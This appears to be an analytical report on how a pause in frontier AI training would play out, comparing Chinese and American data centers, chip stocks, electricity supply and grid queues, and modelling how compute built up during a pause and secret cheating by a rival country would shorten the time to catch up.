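Nobody has published an inventory of the idle centers by size and equipment, so any count relies on judgement. The centers fall into three rough groups.

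Empty buildings are most useful to China if they are new. One computing park in western China has a hall designed for 100,000 Chinese accelerators, and fewer than 20% of its racks have equipment. Filled with Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, the hall would hold about 76,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Horinger has now. It lacks chips, customers, or both. Huxiu estimates that Chinese demand for domestic AI chips is 4.2 million a year and that SMIC could support output of about 2.6 million, so operators of empty halls have to compete for chips with companies that already have buildings.

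The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would be easier to house than Nvidia's latest racks. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts and can run on air cooling, so operators could put one or two in a rack. Together the chips would need about 750 megawatts, or about 2% of the nominal 36 gigawatts of China's 14.45 million standard racks of all kinds in March 2026. If Beijing let the chips in, finding space would probably not delay their installation for long, although many would end up in scattered halls with networks too slow for pretraining.

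Most idle data centers have old or weak chips. A typical one is in a western city and has about 1,000 chips, with racks less than half full and servers less than 30% used. Centers like this cannot pretrain a frontier model. When training restarts, they could take over some inference and free better chips elsewhere, if engineers had already adapted the models to their hardware.

Modern data centers without customers seem to be rare. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). But Guo reports that in clusters of 10,000 or more chips, operators have filled over 70% of the racks while the servers run at only 25% to 40% utilization. Some of that is probably the inefficiency Zhang described. If part of it is idle time, each such cluster could still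 do useful work, since 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would finish a run of 10^25 operations in about five or six weeks. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, one of the claims Cunningham examined in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

No idle Chinese data hall is probably ready for frontier pretraining today, but a few empty ones could probably be ready within three to six months of receiving enough good chips. The rest are a reserve for inference, which is useful to a country with few chips but doesn't change the ranking.

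### The largest sites

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Memphis, had 946 megawatts of IT power, which is the power its computers can draw. By the end of November, its estimate had risen to 1,246 megawatts. The table uses Epoch AI's November figures for the American sites and its latest figures for the Chinese sites.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
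|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.8 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.8 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |

A megawatt of power supports about 40% as much computing in Horinger as in Memphis, because Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of electricity. Spare buildings and power would therefore add less computing capacity in China than the same amount would in the United States.

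Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger, published by Epoch AI in November, is the most careful public study of a Chinese AI site. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units and estimate how much heat they could remove, then inferred that four buildings could support 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour suggested that three of the four were running. Assuming that Huawei installs its chips four months after selling them, they estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these chips amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's September capacity and 5% to 6% of the newer figure.

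Their range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the true share could be half or almost double the central estimate. Even 141,000 would be about a tenth of Colossus 2. As a second check, the 105,000 chips are about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March, a plausible share for a flagship site. They think that only VNET's site and Huawei's campus at Wuhu match or slightly exceed Horinger, though a Chinese company could have a large cluster in a building that does not stand out from above. In August, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counted three Chinese sites among the 60 or so that Epoch then tracked.

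The gap will probably persist for the next two years. VNET's site, which may be for ByteDance, is due to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Horinger should reach 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the world's largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

Operators often divide a large site among users instead of running one large job on it. Epoch once projected that the largest training run might use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by around 2027 if trends held. That looks high given Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models. At today's run sizes, the best Chinese sites are big enough to take part in a restart, but one run would take up a whole site for a month, and Colossus 2 could do about a dozen in the same time.

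### From cleared land to the first training run

China has a reputation for building fast, but its AI sites have not gone up faster than the best American ones. Epoch AI's histories, drawn mainly from satellite images, give these dates:

| Site | Land clearing began | First AI chips running | Time | IT power at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months | 239 MW |
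| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | March 2024 | July 2025 | 15 months | 38 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months | 42 MW |

Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts in June 2026, less than 16 months after clearing began, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. This was slower than the target of one gigawatt in 12 months reported by Quartz (2026), but it is the fastest American case, and SpaceX started next to an existing building. Its predecessor, Colossus 1, took 122 days because the company moved into an empty factory, according to gentic.news. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that other large sites typically take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation.

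In China, Guo says, a data center normally takes two to three years to build, and the record is nine months, for a center in Wuhu assembled from prefabricated modules. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years each from the start of the shell. VNET's first group of buildings took about a year each, and its second group is on course to take two years each. The companies may have built slowly because they were short of chips to put in the buildings, in which case these times are weak evidence of how fast Chinese builders could work in a hurry.

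The first training run would come after each of these dates, following weeks or months of testing. A restart that required building a data center from scratch would have to wait about nine months in the best American case and roughly two years in an ordinary case in either country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows only three months to install servers in an empty shell, so China's surplus buildings could save it more than a year if it had the chips. The same is true of any shell that an American company finishes during a pause.

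### American voters and new sites

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on about 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

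The vote is consistent with national polls. In March, 71% of American adults told Gallup they opposed an AI data center in their area. By the summer, 54% told Pew that data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* collects both surveys. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on very large data centers in July. The state has not decided whether the order covers a 500-megawatt project that the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club are fighting in court.

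So far, local opposition has moved or delayed projects more than it has stopped the largest ones. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* found many giant sites still going ahead in November, and a company that loses a vote in one county can try another. Local votes also don't apply to sites that are already running, so they would hardly affect a restart after a short pause. After a five-year pause the effect could be large, because many of the American chips added in that time would need data centers that companies do not yet have permission to build. Phillips Robins et al., writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call the American lead in building speed fragile partly for this reason. Chinese developers face no such votes, though Beijing can also stop local projects.

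### What a long pause would do to the buildings

If only training stopped, inference would keep the good data centers full. Chinese AI services processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Growth like that would first fill the data centers near China's eastern cities, and perhaps some in the west with work that can wait. In North America, about 1% of data center space is vacant, and customers have already leased 95% of what is under construction. Owners would have to move users out at the restart, but a site can change users quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic signed a contract for all of Colossus 1, a 340-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

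Under a full freeze, owners would mothball part of their capacity. The concrete would last, but cooling loops, pumps and backup batteries need maintenance even when the chips are off. A Chinese center with 1,000 chips costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run, and some of that expense would continue without revenue from computing. Small operators that already lose money would probably sell the equipment or convert the buildings to other uses. Permits for half-finished American sites can expire, and a county that had changed its mind could refuse to renew them.

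A country could also finish buildings during the pause, but this is risky. The owners of China's idle centers built for customers they did not have and bought chips that few people wanted. Power per rack has also risen quickly, so a hall fitted out at the start of a long pause may not suit the chips available at the end. It would be safer to put up the shell, secure the electricity, and wait to install the racks and most of the cooling until the chips are known. A treaty ban on such construction would be fairly easy to check for large sites, since Epoch's analysts can follow construction from commercial satellite images.

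## Electricity supply and grid connections

In the United States, arranging a dependable electricity supply for a data center can take longer than making the chips or putting up the building. China adds several times as much generating capacity each year as the United States. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, warned in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", partly because of cheap power, and OpenAI had written of an "electron gap" a month earlier, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. People in the industry often say that electricity limits the United States and chips limit China. The numbers support the claim about China. Electricity does limit many American sites, but even a severe power shortage would leave American companies adding far more compute than Chinese ones for several years.

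### From chips to kilowatts

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put an early count of the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW), or about 0.7 kilowatts each. That figure covers only the chips. To include servers, network switches, cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5. It estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, some 20 million H100-equivalents, would need about 30 GW, or 1.5 kilowatts each.

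Newer chips need less power per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 has about 0.84 kilowatts of IT power for each one. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds 20% for cooling and losses at the big cloud companies' sites and 40% elsewhere, so a modern Nvidia site needs 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in total. OpenAI's average is similar. Its capacity had reached about 1.9 GW by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each.

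Huawei's chips need two to three times as much power per H100-equivalent. The figure at Horinger is 2.1 kilowatts of IT power. Cunningham gives 23 megawatts for 16,000 Ascends in Huawei's linked systems, or about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent if they are 910Cs. The newer Ascend 950 appears to need more, partly because H100-equivalents count 8-bit arithmetic, at which the 950 is slower than the 910C. Epoch AI expects a Horinger building designed for the 950, due to open in early 2028, to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

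| Power for one million H100-equivalents | Computers only | Whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Nvidia chips | 0.84 GW | 1.0–1.2 GW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.9–2.1 GW | 2.7–2.9 GW |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (projected) | 3.6 GW | 5.1 GW |

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Growth at the largest sites is consistent with that rate. Since 2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven months, which implies about 1.4 times as much compute per watt each year. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its Blackwell chips, but a seller's figure probably describes a favourable case.

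### China's generating capacity

China had 4,160 GW of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026), which reports National Energy Administration data. The increase was about 409 GW. China added about 540 GW in calendar 2025 and about 270 GW in the first ten months of 2026. Year-on-year growth was 14.2% in April, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). It fell to 10.8% in June, probably because developers had rushed to finish solar farms before new pricing rules took effect in June 2025.

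Solar provided about 186 GW of the latest twelve months' increase and wind about 118 GW, and neither runs on demand. The other 105 GW or so came from coal, gas, hydro, nuclear and smaller sources, most of which operators can call on when they need them. For comparison, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) expects the United States to add 31 GW of solar and 10 GW of wind in 2026. (The EIA is the American government's energy statistics agency.)

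China's spare generating capacity is harder to measure. Chinese power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is a third of the time, but this low figure makes spare capacity look larger than it is, because solar panels produce nothing at night.

Growth in output is a better guide. Large power producers generated only 1.8% more electricity in those ten months. China generates more than 9,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the extra output equals a little under 20 GW running continuously, while controllable capacity rose by about 105 GW. Peak demand may have grown faster than average demand, and some new plants replace old ones, but the margin is still large compared with what AI needs. The 2.2 to 3.1 million H100-equivalents likely to be in China at the end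 of 2026 would draw at most 9 GW, even if all were Ascend 910Cs.

Much of the new wind and solar capacity is in the north and west, while most of China's people, factories and AI users are in the east. In 2022 Beijing launched "East Data, West Computing", which steers data centers to hubs in places such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou and connects them to the eastern cities. It is meant to take advantage of the fact that data is easier to move across a continent than electricity. According to Hanso, the programme's target was 300 exaflops (3 × 10^20 operations a second, at 32-bit precision) of national computing capacity by 2025. The hubs still need controllable power because training clusters run through the night.

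The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips. The discount offsets some of the chips' inefficiency but barely changes the cost of compute. A million H100-equivalents of Ascend 910Cs, running all year at 2.9 GW, would use about 25 terawatt-hours, which would cost $1.5 billion at an assumed 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Building that much capacity would cost about $79 billion, based on Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents. Halving the power bill would save about $750 million a year, or about 1% of the construction cost.

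### The American shortage of firm power

If 72% of the world's AI chips are in the United States, they needed about 22 GW at the end of 2025. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis forecast that tracks individual buildings, projects that American data centers will add another 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. The total at the end of 2026 would be about 43 GW, or about 8% of average American electricity output, though chips rarely all run at full power at once.

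The grid lacks firm capacity, the part of a power plant's output that operators can count on when demand peaks. Operators count only part of a solar farm's capacity as firm, because all solar farms in a region stop producing at about the same hour, and that part shrinks as developers build more of them. Four-hour batteries also add less firm capacity as their number grows, because once a grid has enough of them to cover short gaps, the remaining danger is from longer ones. After these discounts, Ontiveros and colleagues expect the whole country to add barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, which data centers have to share with factories and homes.

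Gas plants would help most, but the country will add less than 10 GW of them in each of 2026 and 2027. Manufacturers now take three to four years to deliver a large gas turbine, or one of the transformers that raise a plant's output to grid voltage, when they normally took about 18 months. Developing a gas plant therefore takes at least four years, up from about two.

Planners calculate how much new demand a region can take by subtracting peak demand and a required reserve from its firm capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that the result for the United States is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, secured about 134 GW in its auction for 2027–28. That gives it a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a shortfall of 6.5 GW. The same amount of power could run recent Nvidia chips equivalent to about 6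 million H100s, roughly twice the compute located in China.

### Queues for plants and for data centers

New power plants have to wait for permission to connect to the grid because its operator must first study how each one would change the flow of power. The median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. A July 2026 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, summarised by the American Public Power Association, found 2,061 GW of plants and batteries waiting to connect at the end of 2025, 10% less than a year earlier. The median project took more than three years to get a connection agreement and more than five to start operating.

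Most projects that request a grid connection are never built. By the end of 2025, developers had completed only 13% of the capacity for which they requested connections between 2000 and 2020, and had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing a connection agreement. In PJM, projects with signed agreements for about 24 GW have fallen through since 2020, mostly because of problems with permits, supplies and financing. The queue is therefore a poor guide to future supply, but its mix is shifting toward gas. Gas capacity in the queue rose 86% in 2025 to 253 GW, and Interconnection.fyi, which counts somewhat differently, listed 414 GW by August 2026.

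Data centers wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. By August, customers had asked to connect an estimated 474 GW in Texas alone (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). In June, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, said data centers made up almost 90% of its queue (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Many of these requests are speculative, since a developer can apply in several places and build in only one.

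In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators and ERCOT to stop approving data center connections until they had audited the queue (Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported that ERCOT expected to finish by December. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the halt put 20% of the American data center pipeline at risk of delay, and that this share would rise the longer the halt lasted (Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). Projects that had already connected kept growing. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the EIA still expects the region that includes Texas to contribute the most to growth in national electricity sales.

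### Building a private power plant

Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection build generators on their own side of the electricity meter. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that by September 2026 manufacturers had binding orders for 75 GW of this equipment for AI, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter. Only about 3 GW of data centers will run on it by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind these numbers, so outsiders cannot easily check them, but the named projects are real and large. For example, OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines to power 1.4 GW of computers with no grid connection.

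AI companies have a financial incentive to build power plants quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for 1 GW of computers costs about $5 billion, while selling the output of AI models can bring in $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt. At that rate, revenue would cover the cost of the plant in under three weeks. The revenue figure is the top of what the market pays today, but even a tenth of it would cover the plant in about six months. AI companies also accept less reliable power than they used to. Some of Meta's sites aim for 99% uptime, which allows about three and a half days of outages a year. After an outage, a training run can restart from its last checkpoint.

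Permits for a power plant take longer to get than the equipment. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of nitrogen oxides or carbon monoxide faces a full federal air-quality review, which can add years. SpaceX put Colossus 2's power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. The state let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary units without an air permit, and later approved 41 permanent ones. Oracle's 1.3 GW project in New Mexico, however, switched to fuel cells after permit delays and also had trouble with its gas pipeline.

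### Joining the grid on condition

Grids need most of their capacity only on a few very hot or cold days, so a data center that agrees to use less power on those days can connect before new plants are ready. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take about 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%. The estimate leaves out limits on local power lines. AI companies have ordered about the same capacity in private generators.

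An AI company could accept such terms more easily than a steelworks could, because it can send some user queries to data centers in other regions and pause a training run for a few hours. An energy advisory board saw value in this flexibility but concluded that it doesn't replace firm power, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. Texas already applies a version of the idea to data centers that take power directly from an existing plant. Under two arrangements approved by May, the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes of an order from ERCOT, and the data center must cut back or switch to backup power.

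Elsewhere the rules are still unsettled. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, found that the big grid operators' rules for large users appeared inadequate (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer, predicted that customers ready to cut their electricity use would get power first (Savalia, 2026, *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*). But in October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for cutting off large users that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand, partly because the plan intruded on the states' powers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

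On 16 November five grid operators filed proposals with FERC for connecting large electricity users. PJM proposed studying new plants and new large users together in a one-year review, while others proposed rules for flexible users or for those who bring their own capacity (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If FERC accepts PJM's proposal and PJM keeps to its schedule, a data center there could know its connection terms within a year, though building the lines and plants would take longer.

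### Are American chips waiting for power?

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was no longer the supply of chips but a lack of powered buildings to put them in, and that some chips might sit in inventory as a result. Ontiveros and colleagues describe how a utility promises a developer 500 megawatts for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. The utility often pays no penalty.

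Neither account shows how many chips are idle, but chip supply can be roughly compared with data center capacity. The United States added about 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At 1.1 kilowatts each, they need about 24 GW, and SemiAnalysis expects 21 GW of new data centers. The gap of 3 GW, or some 3 million H100-equivalents, is well within the error of both estimates. The comparison suggests that chip supply and powered data center capacity have grown by roughly the same amount, with shortages at particular companies and sites. Epoch AI similarly argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think.

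The next two years look tighter. In the slower American case described earlier, the country adds 46 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 97 million in 2028, which would need about 36 GW and 54 GW if efficiency improves by 40% a year. The grid's 15 GW or so of new firm capacity would cover less than half of either year's needs even if data centers got all of it. Private plants and flexible connections would have to supply the rest, so most of the 75 GW on order would have to be running by the end of 2028. Delays are likely at that scale, and electricity could well hold back part of the American buildout in those years.

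### How many chips China would need

China has the reverse problem, with ample power but too few good chips. Its idle data centers lack customers or good chips. The 105 GW of controllable capacity that China added in a year could run enough Ascend 910Cs to match about 36 million H100s. That is roughly as much compute as the United States has today and at least eleven times what China has at home. *AI's bottleneck is power*, a translated analysis by Weijin Research, also argues that China's immediate problem is turning power into usable compute.

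Abundant electricity already helps China by making inefficient chips tolerable. An American company with a fixed grid connection would lose more than half its compute if it switched from Nvidia chips to Huawei Ascends. A Chinese company can compensate for the Ascends' inefficiency by connecting more power.

China's power advantage would change the ranking only if China had enough chips to overtake a United States that lacked the power to run all of its own. The 21 GW of new power that American sites get for AI in 2026 would run 19 million H100-equivalents. If they get only 21 GW more each year from 2027 to 2030, and efficiency rises 40% a year, the new power would run another 27 million in 2027, 37 million in 2028, 52 million in 2029 and 73 million in 2030. With the 36 million already in the country, the total would be about 225 million.

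China would need a chip stock of that size by the end of 2030 to draw level. In the high case for Chinese chipmaking, it would have about 50 million. It would still need about 130 million if American power additions were half as large, and about 110 million, about twice the high case, if efficiency did not improve at all. China could power its 50 million with about 145 GW, which is less than the controllable capacity it would add in a year and a half at the current pace, so chips would still be the constraint.

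A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China may have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography and the United States will face worse power shortages. The high case is compatible with this, since it has China adding 59 million H100-equivalents in 2031 alone. But overtaking would require everything to go right for Chinese memory and logic chips, and years of severe power shortages in the United States.

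China's electricity advantage matters most under a pause that loosens the chip trade. If a pause included a deal to sell China recent Nvidia hardware equivalent to 10 million H100s, the chips would need about 11 GW. China could supply that with about a tenth of the controllable generating capacity it adds in a year, while an American developer looking for 11 GW would have to queue for a grid connection.

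### What a pause would do to the shortage

Developers who restart training on chips that served users during the pause need little or no extra electricity, because the chips draw roughly as much power for either task. They need extra electricity mainly for chips that arrive during the pause.

If only training stopped, a pause of one or two years would do little to ease the American power shortage. Factories would keep delivering chips, and the power plants opening in that time would be ones companies have already ordered. A gas plant started in January 2027 would open in 2031. A five-year pause would help more. In the slower American case, the power needed for new chips rises only from 58 GW in 2029 to 62 GW in 2030 and 67 GW in 2031, because efficiency gains offset most of the growth in the number of chips. SemiAnalysis expects American data center capacity to be growing by 84 GW a year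 in 2030. If builders kept to that pace, supply would overtake need around 2030, and most chips would already have power if training restarted after that.

That depends on investors continuing to pay. They would have good reason to as long as companies could still sell inference, since that revenue pays for power plants so quickly. But a ceiling on capability would let more companies reach it, and competition among similar models would probably push prices down. Speculative projects in the Texas queue would be dropped first. Contracts would hold many of the others in place, because utilities increasingly demand letters of credit or promises to pay for power whether or not the customer uses it. Switch, a data center company, arranged a credit facility of several billion dollars in 2026 to back such obligations.

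Private power plants are easier to abandon. Holbrook and colleagues report that a resale market for turbines from failed projects already exists. Resale reduces the harm because the equipment goes to developers who can use it, and it would shorten the wait for other buyers. Cancelling orders for unbuilt turbines does more harm, because manufacturers would have less reason to expand.

A full freeze would disrupt power plant construction much more in the United States than in China. With no new chips to run, American data center companies would not need more electricity, and many would cancel plants meant only for their data centers. Homes and factories could use the power from plants connected to the grid, but new data centers would have to compete with them for it after the freeze. Chinese power companies build mainly to meet the country's general demand, so they would probably keep building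 much as before.

The United States could limit the loss if the agreement allowed power construction to continue and the government paid to finish plants that investors had abandoned. At $5 billion a gigawatt, 20 GW would cost about $100 billion. Plants with a grid connection could sell their electricity during the pause, but those without one, such as OpenAI's in Shackelford County, would sit idle until the chips came back.

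## How compute built up during a pause speeds the restart

If chip factories, data centers and power plants keep growing while training stops, each country ends the pause with far more computing capacity than it had at the start. Compute overhang is the part of that growth that developers could not use for frontier training during the pause but can use as soon as it ends. During a pause that stops only training, most of these chips would be serving users. A larger stock of chips lets a developer finish each training run sooner, try more experiments at once and, when AI systems can do research themselves, run more of those systems. Researchers disagree about how much faster progress would be. For a hundredfold rise in compute, two recent models imply speed-ups of 10 times and 25 times.

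### How more chips become faster research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published two papers in November 2026 about pausing while compute keeps growing. They cover what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate the coding in AI research and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Today's frontier AI has not reached this period. The papers take their timings from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and these timings are judgments rather than measurements.

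In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan uses this law of progress:

speed of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

Research productivity, or how much research progress a lab gets from a given amount of compute, rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models help more with research. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute doubles the speed of research, and ten times the compute makes it about 3.2 times as fast. Diminishing returns are plausible because experiments run in parallel often overlap, or would have been more useful if researchers had seen each other's results first.

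Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a lab normally spends half of its compute on research to make models more capable. After a one-year pause, the lab's compute has quadrupled, so one eighth of it equals half of the old stock. If the lab keeps spending one eighth on research as its stock grows, it always has the research compute it would have had a year earlier without the pause. It therefore reaches each milestone one year late, with seven eighths of its compute free for other uses. After a two-year pause, it would need only one thirty-second of its compute for research.

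A lab in a hurry would go on spending half. At any given level of capability it would then move twice as fast after a one-year pause and four times as fast after a two-year pause. In Gan's model, the length of the takeoff period in months after a pause of d months is

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × 2^(−d/12))

By this calculation, the takeoff period lasts 18 months with no pause, 11.2 months after a one-year pause, and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. It still lasts more than half as long after a one-year pause because compute would also have grown eightfold over the 18 months without one. A one-year pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff period by only about five months.

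AI chips are now accumulating more slowly than Gan's rate of doubling every six months. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and the takeoff still takes 18 months without a pause, the same law gives a takeoff of 12.7 months after a one-year pause, 8.7 months after two years, and about two and a half months after five years. At Gan's rate, the takeoff after a five-year pause would take about one month.

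Growth may slow further as projects get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the compute. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Adjusting for longer lead times, Epoch moves that to about 2035. A long pause would build up less overhang than a simple extrapolation suggests.

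### A rival that advances in secret

Gan's second paper puts two countries into the model. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan asks how long a paused leader would stay ahead if the other side secretly went on training. The follower starts six months behind and moves forward in two ways:

follower's speed = its own research + 0.106 × the gap in capability

The last term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower. It closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but near the end the follower has to rely on its own slow research. The follower therefore needs 12 months to reach a halted leader that was only six months ahead.

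If the follower's own research never sped up, it would take about 16 months to catch up with the same inputs. Growing compute accounts for most of the difference. It also shortens the catch-up when the secret advance begins later in the pause, because the visible gap stays the same while the follower's compute grows to four times its original level after one year and sixteen times after two. The follower catches up in 8.61 months if it starts cheating after one year, and in 5.74 months if it starts after two. These times fall more slowly than research speeds up, because diffusion doesn't depend on the follower's compute.

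All of these figures are for a scenario in which one country cheats while the other stays paused. They do not show how long China would need to catch up after a lawful restart, when the leader would be training too. They also depend on illustrative inputs, and no one has measured the 81%. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the other numbers to fit them.

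Gan also varied how much compute the follower has, while keeping the six-month lag:

| Follower's research compute relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at start of pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% (Gan's baseline) | 12.0 months | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| About 7% | 9.1 months | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| Equal, with no diffusion | 4.4 months | 2.37 | 1.22 |

Gan states the follower's research speed as a fraction of the leader's. The percentages here are shares of the leader's compute, found by squaring that fraction because research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.5. The United States has roughly twelve to sixteen times as much AI compute as China, so China has 6% to 8% of the American amount. The 7% case is therefore closer to the present balance than Gan's baseline, and it would give the United States about three months less warning at the start.

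The baseline also assumes that compute grows equally fast on both sides, which overstates how quickly the follower could catch up after a short pause. Gan's follower has 16 times its original compute after two years, but in the low and high cases for Chinese chipmaking described earlier, China's stock would be only about 1.7 to 4 times as large. With that much growth, the baseline follower would need roughly nine to eleven months, perhaps a little more, to catch up after a two-year pause, instead of 5.74 months. Equal growth is more plausible over five years, when the American stock grows about 24-fold in the slower case and China's grows between 9-fold and 41-fold.

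These times limit how long inspectors have to notice cheating. If they discovered a violation ten months after it began, a baseline follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would still be behind the frozen leader, but one that started a year into the pause would already have passed it. Gan calls this shrinking margin the agreement's clock.

To estimate when a pause agreement would break down, Gan built a game in which each country weighs the temptation to cheat against the cost of monitoring. At the start, deterrence requires about a one-in-three chance of catching a violation within 12 months. As the catch-up time shortens, each side needs more monitoring to deter the other. With Gan's chosen payoffs, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much,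 the agreement could last to month 31.8. At double the cost, neither side would sign. The payoffs are invented, so the dates mean little, but the direction of the effect is much less sensitive to them. In every case Gan tried where the leader had some time to respond at the start, it had less after two years.

### The "dry tinder" argument

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by the research organisation Forethought in July 2026, describes a much larger speed-up. It compares the machines built under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, to dry tinder piled up around a fire. Plan A would hold back software progress from about 2030 while the stock of compute kept growing, about fivefold a year at first. There would be about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and the stock would grow roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

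Forethought warns of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which speed up the research again. Software improvements alone could cause such an explosion, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a software-driven explosion could be especially fast because better training methods, unlike chips, do not have to be manufactured. Soon after AI can fully automate AI research, it would be possible to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and a larger stock of chips could run more of them.

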